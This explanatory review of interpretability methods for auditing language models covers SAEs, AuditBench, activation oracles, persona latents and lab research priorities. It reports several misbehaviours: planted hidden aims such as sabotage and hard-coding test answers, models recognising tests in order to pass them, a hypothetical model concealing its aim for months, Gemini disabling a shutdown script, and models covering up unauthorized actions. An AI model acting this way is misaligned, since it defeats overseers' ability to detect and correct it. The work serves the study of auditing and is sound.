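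Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, had a more encouraging result with an SAE whose training text did not include the planted documents. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the same hidden aim and ran it on prompts from its own training set. One of the 20 most active latents fired both on the planted documents and when the model exploited an error, for example by recommending films or using needless decimal places. But in the original Llama, this latent responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry. An auditor who relied on a label based on that text would probably have ignored the latent, and the researchers didn't test whether it would help anyone find the hidden aim.

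### Auditing agents and false alarms

Researchers can run an AI agent on the same auditing game many times, whereas people can't play again once they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

The auditing game couldn't measure false alarms because it had no harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. The test was fairly easy because the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behaviour.

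### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues designed AuditBench to compare tools across many models. They used two methods to plant each of its 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. One was to train on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other was to train on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which testers had observed the behaviour.

The training against confession described earlier was the milder of two kinds. The stricter kind also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Each behaviour therefore has four versions.

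The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the test model, and in most settings it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. In each setting, the team ran the investigator 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
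|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of conversations held by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box. In text completion, the test model continues raw text instead of replying as a chatbot. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the test model's reply. These techniques helped only when a second model supplied varied prompts. Without those prompts, the investigator never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

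SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four kinds of model. On the document-trained models with the milder training against confession, white-box tools averaged a 46.9 per cent success rate, compared with 40.2 per cent for chat alone. On models with the stricter training, they did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than chat.

Much of text completion's success also came from the document-trained models, where it found the behaviour in 86.6 per cent of runs after the milder training and 82.6 per cent after the stricter. This may be partly because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour is likely to mention that behaviour when continuing a document. No tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from conversations and then received the stricter training.

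### Latents that helped and latents that didn't

The SAE helped greatly with one behaviour, a scepticism about AI regulation that appears when users discuss specific legislation. In one document-trained model, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the investigator to ask about AI policy, and the answers revealed the bias. Text completion and prefilling, both with a helper, worked even better on this model, succeeding in 15 runs each. An activation oracle, which answers questions about activations, succeeded in 14.

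In another case, the investigator saw a relevant SAE latent but didn't follow it up. The model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers the tests expect. The latent was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking whether the model cheated on tests.

A third behaviour is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. No white-box tool helped find it. User sampling with a helper succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The SAE tool read activations only from 50 general prompts, which may never have triggered the behaviour.

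This was a limited test of SAEs. The team used a single SAE at layer 50 on a fixed set of prompts, while the winning team in the auditing game chose its own prompts. A stronger investigator might also have made better use of the programming latent.

A tool's design can matter as much as its type. AuditBench's honesty steering adds a direction meant to make the model more honest, but the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a new honesty direction and a better way of applying it. On the document-trained models, these raised the success rate from 35–39 per cent with the original tool to 83–91 per cent. Text completion, a black-box tool, does about as well on the same models, so black-box tools may not keep their lead.

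Some test models may also show their behaviour too weakly for a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3 14B. Seven passed, meaning they showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen did. AuditBench's main results come from the Llama versions, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

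### Natural language autoencoders

An SAE gives an auditor a list of latents to interpret. A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, gives a few short paragraphs of text. It consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector in place of a token and writes an explanation. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and tries to reproduce the vector. Training makes this loss small, on average over many activation vectors:

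loss = ‖x − R(V(x))‖²

Here x is the activation vector, V(x) is the verbaliser's text and R(V(x)) is the reconstruction. An SAE's loss includes the same kind of reconstruction error, but an SAE reconstructs x from latents instead of text. The researchers train the reconstructor to predict x from the text. They train the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions.

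This loss doesn't require the text to make sense, and some early runs produced garbled explanations that still reconstructed activations well. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both networks on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. After this stage, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60 to 80 per cent. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the figure only slightly, so the networks don't seem to rely on a private code.

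Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) then tested the method on the model from the auditing game, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. To win, the auditor had to discover that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited errors in reward models. In the main test, the auditor couldn't search the training data, and the autoencoder's training text didn't include the planted documents. The auditor won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the explanations. Without them, it won less than 3 per cent of the time, even when it had other interpretability tools.

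In a typical successful audit, the auditor got the model to show one of its behaviours, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, and read explanations that described it as a known bias of reward models. An SAE trained on similar general text revealed latents for individual behaviours but not for the idea that connects them. The autoencoder that wrote the explanations had an advantage because both of its networks started from the test model's own weights, which already contained the planted knowledge. An auditor of a real model could also start from that model's weights. The layer mattered too, since explanations from an autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular behaviours but not reward models.

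Repeating the audit could make a 15 per cent success rate quite useful, since ten independent attempts would have an 80 per cent chance of producing at least one correct report. But in the experiment, a grader that knew the answer identified the correct reports. A real auditor would need another way to decide which of the ten to believe, and most would probably be wrong. AuditBench's rule of accepting any of ten guesses has the same problem.

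The explanations also helped auditors who could search all of the training data. Auditors did better, though, when they could search only the pretraining text, which contained the planted documents. Those with all the data mostly searched data from the later stages of training, where they expected to find the cause.

The explanations often include false details. For example, one explanation of a text about Korean historical records included a source the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were more accurate than specific ones, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. An auditor can check claims about the input by reading it, but claims about what the model was thinking are much harder to check. Anthropic still uses the method in audits of Claude, along with other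 evidence.

The method takes a lot of compute because the verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle also turns activations into text, but it answers a question from the auditor. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a copy of the model on activations paired with questions with known answers. The questions cover the instructions the model received, yes-or-no judgements about a text, and the words just before or after the activation.

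One test used models that hint at a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. Across four auditing tasks, it matched or beat every earlier white-box method, and on three of them it matched or beat the best method of any kind.

An auditor's question can lead the oracle to a wrong answer. If asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may make a plausible guess instead of reading the answer from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a natural language autoencoder gets no such cue. An oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text, which the auditor could have read directly.

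In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training questions and other parts of the method. They call the gains in capability marginal, though the new oracles gave fewer vague or invented answers. They also recommend asking the same question several times. In a version of the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. Sampling ten answers and keeping only cases where at least eight agreed raised accuracy to 94.3 per cent, but left only a fifth of the cases.

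Accuracy can also vary from one model to another. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested an oracle on eight models that lie about a hidden goal, using thresholds that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of honest answers. The oracle caught 6 per cent of one model's lies and between 13 and 99 per cent of the other seven models' lies.

### Searching stored activations

In the auditing game, a plain search of the training data sometimes worked as well as an SAE. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) ask whether trained tools in general find more than a search could. They stored 26 million activation vectors from general text, each with the passage it came from. An AI agent looks up the stored vectors closest to the one under study, reads their passages and guesses what the passages have in common. It then subtracts the direction for that concept and searches again for the next concept.

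On Gemma 2 9B, this method beat both an SAE and an activation oracle at several tasks, including extracting secrets from fine-tuned models. It is also easy to extend. The agent initially did badly on summaries of US Congress bills because the store contained few legal texts, and adding a small set of them fixed this. An SAE with the same gap would need retraining. The result gives trained tools a baseline that takes less compute, but it doesn't show that they only retrieve their training data.

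### Reference feature atlases

A dictionary for a single model doesn't show which of its latents are unusual. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, use other models as a baseline. They run four reference models on the same text and train one dictionary of 65,536 latents to reconstruct the activations of all four. To audit a fifth model, they keep the dictionary fixed and fit only a new decoder, D, which predicts the fifth model's activation vector x from the shared latents z. The part it fails to predict is

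r = x − Dz

They then train a small SAE on r. The shared dictionary should account for most of what the models have in common, so anything unique to the fifth model should be easier to find in r.

Wu and Che planted three odd aims in versions of Mistral and Qwen, including promoting an invented dessert brand. They ranked latents by how much more active they were on answers that showed the aim than on others. A latent for the planted aim came first in all six runs. For comparison, the best relevant latent on Mistral ranked 12th on average in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder, a dictionary trained jointly on two models. Suppressing the directions of the top six latents stopped the planted behaviour entirely.

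The better ranking might save an auditor only a little reading, since anyone who looked at the top 20 latents would usually find the aim with any of the three methods. The ranking also requires answers that already show the behaviour, and getting those is often the hard part of an audit. A fault that all the reference models share would look normal.

The method also found that an unmodified Qwen2.5 model distinctively frames political topics around law and order. Suppressing the relevant latents reduced this framing, but with no planted behaviours to check against, there is no way to measure what the method missed.

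### A missing test for circuits

AuditBench does not give auditors attribution graphs, and no other public benchmark appears to. It is therefore unknown whether circuit tracing would help auditors find planted behaviours more often.

A graph explains a single answer, so it would be most useful to an auditor who had already found a suspicious answer and wanted to know its cause. Researchers could test this in the auditing game by giving an agent the omelette recipe and a graph for the word "chocolate", then measuring how often the agent traced the cause to reward models. The result would depend partly on whether the transcoder behind the graph had a latent for reward-model bias.

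### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave an unusually clear trace. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds this trace by running 10,000 unrelated web texts through the model before and after fine-tuning, subtracting the earlier activations from the later ones on the first five tokens, and averaging the differences.

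To see why this works, suppose fine-tuning on baking documents adds the same small "baking" vector to every activation. The subtraction removes what the two models share, and averaging cancels most of what varies between texts, leaving the baking vector. Researchers can translate it into related words or add it to the model's activations to see what the model writes. In one case, a model that was asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist wrote about making cakes instead.

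The study covered 33 test models. An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good as chat-only agents at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning, and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details. Such traces might also have helped Shone and Dunlap find hidden behaviours by comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning.

The trace seems to come from training examples that all share a theme. Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed it, although some models then learned the intended behaviour less well. Several of the tests above already used models trained on mixed data. Half of the conversations used to plant AuditBench's behaviours were ordinary, as was 90 per cent of the training data for the secret-word models in the activation oracle study.

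The test model in the auditing game was trained to exploit flaws in reward models. This aim is more realistic than most planted aims, because real models also exploit such flaws, for instance by flattering users. The test model even exploited flaws it had not been trained to exploit. But it learned about those flaws from documents that described them explicitly, which helped the auditors.

It isn't clear which tools benefit most from these artefacts. A trace in the activations should help white-box tools, while training on documents helps text completion. A behaviour that emerged gradually from many kinds of training data might offer neither advantage. AuditBench's results for the same behaviour also varied greatly with how the team had planted it, so its ranking of tools may not hold for behaviours that arise by accident.

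## What do features and circuits each add to an audit of a real model?

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they can check whether an auditor's answer is correct. An audit of a real model usually starts with odd behaviour whose cause nobody knows. Researchers have investigated a few such cases using features, circuits or both.

### A model that recognised its tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on it and measured a misalignment rate of 0 per cent. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this result was misleading, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them.

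Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from the model's activations and reran the tests. The model then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Access to the model's internals had exposed a problem that the ordinary tests missed.

The case is weaker evidence for SAEs, which did no better than simple steering. The best steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. As in the probing studies, researchers did not need an SAE latent when they could write examples of the concept they wanted.

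The figure of 8 per cent also depends on which direction is used for steering. Several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours of concern. Steering can also cause bad behaviour as a side effect, and Nanda and colleagues consider ruling this out a core difficulty. The result therefore shows that 0 per cent was too low, but not how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

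Anthropic had the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5. In one set of extreme scenarios, the model often said it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to be representative. Anthropic therefore left the full results out of the model's system card (the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and risks), according to a passage quoted by Simon Willison.

### Persona latents in GPT-4o

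SAEs were more useful when researchers did not know which concept to look for. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. This was puzzling because writing insecure code and being generally evil seem like quite different things to learn.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the connection at OpenAI. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o, using some of the model's pretraining text. They also fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples each of bad code or bad advice on topics such as health, law and car maintenance. Then they compared the models in four steps:

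1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test questions and measured how much each latent's average activation had changed.
2. They ranked the latents by their increase and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered with each of these latents and picked the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding a latent's direction to the original model had to make it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models had to make them less so. They limited the strength so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent.
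4. They read the texts that activated these ten latents.

The latent with the strongest effect fired on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. The team called it the "toxic persona" latent. Steering GPT-4o towards it made the model answer like a comically evil character, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine latents involved sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

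These labels suggested that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious or sarcastic character, one of many kinds that GPT-4o learned to imitate during pretraining. Fine-tuning would do this because strengthening such a character makes bad advice more likely, and the character's other habits would come with it. After the team rewarded reasoning models for wrong answers, the models sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning, which gave some support for this explanation without any access to internals.

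Later work makes it less likely that the result is specific to one model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of comparison in four open models. Steering single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in aligned models and returned misaligned models to near their original rates. Fine-tuning had also weakened latents for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of the harmful latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

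*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) lists several other studies that found persona-like directions with different methods, and argues that such work needs a matched random control. If researchers test 1,000 latents and report the ten with the largest effects, readers need to know what equally strong steering in random directions would do. The paper also extracts its persona directions before any model becomes misaligned, which makes them better evidence of a cause than directions extracted from an already misaligned model.

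### A possible early warning

The OpenAI team also mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions. The toxic persona latent became clearly more active when only 5 per cent of the examples (300 of 6,000) were bad, although the models still scored 0 per cent on the misalignment test. The score rose above zero only when a quarter of the health advice or three-quarters of the code was bad.

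In another experiment, the same latent became more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, even though the latent had been chosen for a different kind of misalignment. That model also scored 0 per cent on the main test, but it was more deceptive than before and more likely to undermine oversight.

This is promising for auditing, but a useful test must also avoid flagging harmless models. The latent perfectly separated the aligned and misaligned models in the study, but all of them came from short fine-tuning runs on similar data. A developer would need to measure the latent after many ordinary training runs to decide how large an increase should cause concern.

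The team acknowledges that its audit was easy because the researchers already knew the behaviour, could reproduce it at will and had questions that revealed it. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so the misaligned latents were likely to be among those that changed most. When the researchers dropped the test questions and ranked latents by their change on the fine-tuning data alone, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100. An auditor could plausibly read 100 labels, but the team does not know how well the steering step would work without a known behaviour to measure.

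Fixing the misaligned model did not require an SAE either. Fine-tuning it on a few hundred good examples almost eliminated the misalignment, even when the model had learned from bad code and the good examples were health advice. The SAE provided the explanation and a possible early warning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI write that it also led them to these results faster than simpler methods of finding directions. They are less sure how the latents work together to produce particular behaviours, and suggest that finding out may require investigating circuits.

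### Wrong answers under harm pressure

*Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) shows what a circuit can add to an audit of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers at Anthropic asked the model 129 two-choice questions, and it answered them all correctly. They then put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would use the answer to cause harm. With these statements added, the model answered only 62 questions correctly, or 48.1 per cent.

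That is about what guessing would achieve. A model that reliably chose the wrong answer would have scored close to zero, so the result looks more like interference than a consistent policy of lying. But accuracy alone can't show where the interference happens. The researchers considered three possibilities:

- The statement changes which answer the model represents as true.
- The model selects the right answer as usual, and a later layer switches it.
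- Something keeps the model from selecting the right answer in the first place.

Latents were enough to test the first. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "correct answer" latents that fire on the right option. They were less active under harm pressure, but in 93 per cent of cases they still fired more on the right option than on the wrong one, so the model usually still represented which answer was correct.

The researchers had to look at attention to distinguish the other two. Kamath and colleagues had found heads that normally attend to the option marked by "correct answer" latents. Under harm pressure, these heads often attended to the wrong option. The error had therefore occurred before the heads copied an answer forward, which rules out a late switch as the main cause.

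The researchers broke the attention scores down into contributions from pairs of latents. The usual pair still favoured the right answer, but a "refuse and redirect" latent on the current token and "harm detection" latents on the answer counteracted this. On other texts, the refusal latent fires when the model identifies a harmful request and offers an alternative. Its interaction with harm detection was strongly negative, 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs.

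This could lead to a wrong answer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the usual pair gives the right answer a score of 3 and the wrong one a score of 1. The right answer is also more harmful to reveal, so harm detection is more active there and the second pair subtracts more from its score.

| Situation | Right answer's score | Wrong answer's score | Head attends more to |
|---|---|---|---|
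| No harmful intent | 3 | 1 | Right answer |
| Harmful intent stated | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | Wrong answer |
| Refusal latent suppressed | 3 | 1 | Right answer |
| Harm detection raised on the wrong answer | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 | Right answer |

The researchers tried the interventions in the last two rows. Suppressing the single refusal latent restored accuracy to 93 per cent, or 120 questions. Making the wrong answer seem more harmful restored it to 81 per cent.

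### What the circuit added to the latent

If the researchers had known only that suppressing a refusal latent restored the right answers, they could have concluded that refusal was involved, which is useful but not very surprising. The latent would have had the same label whether it changed what the model represented as true or switched the answer at the end.

Tracing attention showed where the refusal latent acted. It also showed that the interaction between this latent and the "correct answer" latents was negligible, which corrected the natural guess that the refusal latent suppresses them directly. Finally, it suggested making the wrong answer look more harmful in order to get the right one, an experiment few people would have tried on the basis of a label.

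The researchers also got the same improvement by suppressing the refusal latent only where a subset of middle-layer heads read it. They searched for other latents that interact with it in the same way. One fired when users listed medical symptoms, a case where the model usually declines to diagnose and recommends a doctor. They found a similar pattern when users wanted help with fake invoices and the model offered a template for a real one.

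But the circuit is incomplete. According to the arithmetic in the table, making the right answer seem less harmful should also fix the problem, but in the experiment it did not do so consistently. The model may spread its assessment of harm over many latents and layers, so weakening one is not enough. Parts of the activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct also interacted with the refusal latent, in ways the researchers do not understand. They also do not know where the behaviour came from. The base model, before Anthropic trained it as an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly with or without the harmful statements.

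### Using the two together

The harm-pressure study needed both methods. The attention analysis depended on labelled latents, and the steering experiments tested the hypotheses it produced. Other work at Anthropic also uses connections to interpret latents with ambiguous labels.

In an example from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a group of latents all seem to be about the colour blue. One connects to later latents for the codes that computers use for red, green and blue. This connection helps explain its activating texts, which are about the three colours as a group. Another connects to latents for naming the colour blue. When the researchers inhibited each in turn, only inhibiting the second changed the model's answer, from "blue" to "red". An auditor who chose between them by label alone could easily have tested the first and decided that the concept had no effect.

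A circuit can also give an innocent explanation for suspicious behaviour. In another case from the Transformer Circuits Thread, a Claude Haiku model playing a preschool student says "I don't know" to a question it can normally answer. An auditor might suspect the model of hiding its abilities. In the traced circuit, "preschool student" activates latents for young children, which activate latents for role-playing as a child, and these strengthen "I don't know". Steering with one of the latents for a child's speech could change the model's answers to other prompts, such as a question about its age.

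In these cases, the explanation came from labels and connections, and interventions on the original model tested it. A graph and labels may agree because both come from the same dictionary, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than a successful intervention.

### What recent safety reports rely on

Anthropic's recent safety reports include work on model internals, but this work is a small part of the argument that a model is safe to release. The *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) relies mainly on behaviour tests, monitoring, checks on training and experience with earlier models. It cites white-box investigations of recent models as further reassurance, but says the amount of this work is limited.

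Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four grounds for thinking that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed: experience with earlier models, experiments that tried to train misaligned models, the particular training the models received, and the alignment assessment. Evidence from model internals can contribute to the alignment assessment but is not a separate ground. The report also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

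In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of what models had done in cybersecurity tests. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the alignment chapter of the November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has a white-box section alongside an automated audit of behaviour, tests of honesty and attempts to escape from a sandbox.

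### Features and circuits compared

The table also draws on the earlier evidence about dictionaries and graphs.

| | Features | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Which concepts are active, and which became more active after training? | How did those concepts lead to this answer? |
| Breadth | One dictionary can screen thousands of prompts or compare two versions of a model | One answer, or a narrow family of similar prompts |
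| Labour | Much computing power to train the dictionary, then mostly automatic screening and a short list to read | Usually a dictionary as well, then an hour or two to understand each graph, plus time for experiments |
| Validation needed | Steering in both directions, with random directions and a simple contrast of prompts for comparison | Changing a middle step in the original model, checking effects several steps later, and rewording the prompt |
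| Typical error | Trusting a label too much, or treating a silent latent as proof that a concept is absent | Mistaking one route for the whole explanation, or one prompt's mechanism for a general one |

An auditor with a suspicious answer to explain and limited resources would do well to start with latents, because screening them is faster and may reveal a concept nobody had considered. Tracing a circuit is worth the extra work when different explanations would call for different fixes. For example, if harm pressure had changed what Claude represented as true, developers might have looked for faults in its knowledge. The problem was in attention, so refusal training is a more likely place to look.

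### An aim that never shows

Neither method can show that a model has no hidden aim. Anthropic's April report describes the hardest case, a model that decides it can't risk getting caught and so does nothing wrong for many months, even after release. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, because it expected less capable models to make mistakes first that would reveal the risk.

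Circuit tracing has a particular weakness here because it explains behaviour, and the aim may not yet have produced a suspicious answer to trace. The aim might have affected a harmless answer, if the model behaved well for strategic reasons, but an auditor would have little reason to pick that answer out of millions.

Latents have a better chance in principle, because a model could represent an aim without acting on it. The auditor would still need a prompt that activates the aim, a dictionary with a latent for it, and a label that makes its significance clear. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the toxic persona latent by starting from a known behaviour. Without that starting point, the same search would turn up many latents that changed during training for ordinary reasons.

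A single latent or graph also can't prove that an aim is present, because a model can represent secrecy or power without seeking either. To argue that a latent reflects an aim, researchers would have to show that it influences the model's choices across many situations, including ones where pursuing the aim makes the model worse at its task.

### Why two laboratories changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reduced its work on SAEs in early 2025. That December, Nanda and colleagues announced a broader change, from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They now start from a safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

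They were disappointed with their own and others' progress towards full reverse engineering. SAEs still had large reconstruction errors that showed no sign of going away. When researchers disabled one part of a model, other parts compensated, which made experiments hard to interpret. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on long chains of reasoning and on models that act as agents. Meanwhile, models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when they were being tested.

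They also regretted how they had measured success. For much of 2024 they had tried to improve the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity without knowing how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. They learned more from practical tasks such as detecting harmful requests, which convinced them that SAEs are mainly useful for discovering things researchers didn't expect.

One of their own investigations relied on simple methods and needed neither latents nor a circuit. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that it would shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it seemed confused by conflicting instructions. When the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, it always complied.

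Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift a year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

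Lindsey gives several reasons why present-day safety work needs interpretability. First, reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may be getting less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Second, Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Third, Anthropic wants to anticipate how its training will shape its models' alignment.

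The two laboratories reached similar priorities for partly opposite reasons. DeepMind's team was impressed by how much it could learn from the model's written reasoning, whereas Anthropic's team worries that such reasoning will stop providing useful information. If Anthropic is right, the Gemini investigation may be hard to repeat with later models, and auditors would have more need for white-box tools, though not necessarily for circuits. Monitoring has to keep up with everything a model writes, so probes and latents suit it much better than graphs that take a person hours to understand. Circuits are better suited to investigating a serious incident, when it is worth spending days to explain a few answers.

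### The case for the older programme

Supporters of full reverse engineering want to know a model's mechanisms well enough to predict what it will do in new situations, change its aims safely and audit it with high confidence, according to Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*. The newer approach does not promise this. A steering vector that works in current tests offers no such assurance about a future model.

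In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argued that expecting research to be useful within ten years steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another participant answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps, and that many people think such steps can substantially reduce the risk from AI. A long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability thought the field should have expected to be disappointed.

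*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically that researchers who study internals have to do a lot of extra work and then beat black-box methods that avoid it. It also argues that projects that improve a score survive, whether or not they explain anything. Its example is natural language autoencoders, whose explanations can be false and can't be traced to particular parts of an activation. DeepMind's team can partly answer this objection because its tasks can test understanding directly, for instance by asking researchers to find a hidden aim or predict the effect of changing a prompt.

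The history of the Sonnet 4.5 audit partly supports the critics. According to Nanda and colleagues, the audit began when someone at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey told Nanda and colleagues that measurable tasks are useful for checking a finding at the end but not particularly helpful before then. This supports leaving room for curiosity, which DeepMind's team also does within time limits, but it doesn't show that complete reverse engineering will succeed.

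Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the programme is "probably dead", according to Wiblin's summary of an interview with him. The DeepMind post is more cautious. It calls full reverse engineering one bet among several and says it might work with more time and investment. How much to invest in full reverse engineering depends partly on what developers will need to show. Partial tools could be enough if developers only have to catch and explain most bad behaviour. Showing that a very capable model has no dangerous aim would require something much closer to a complete account of the model.
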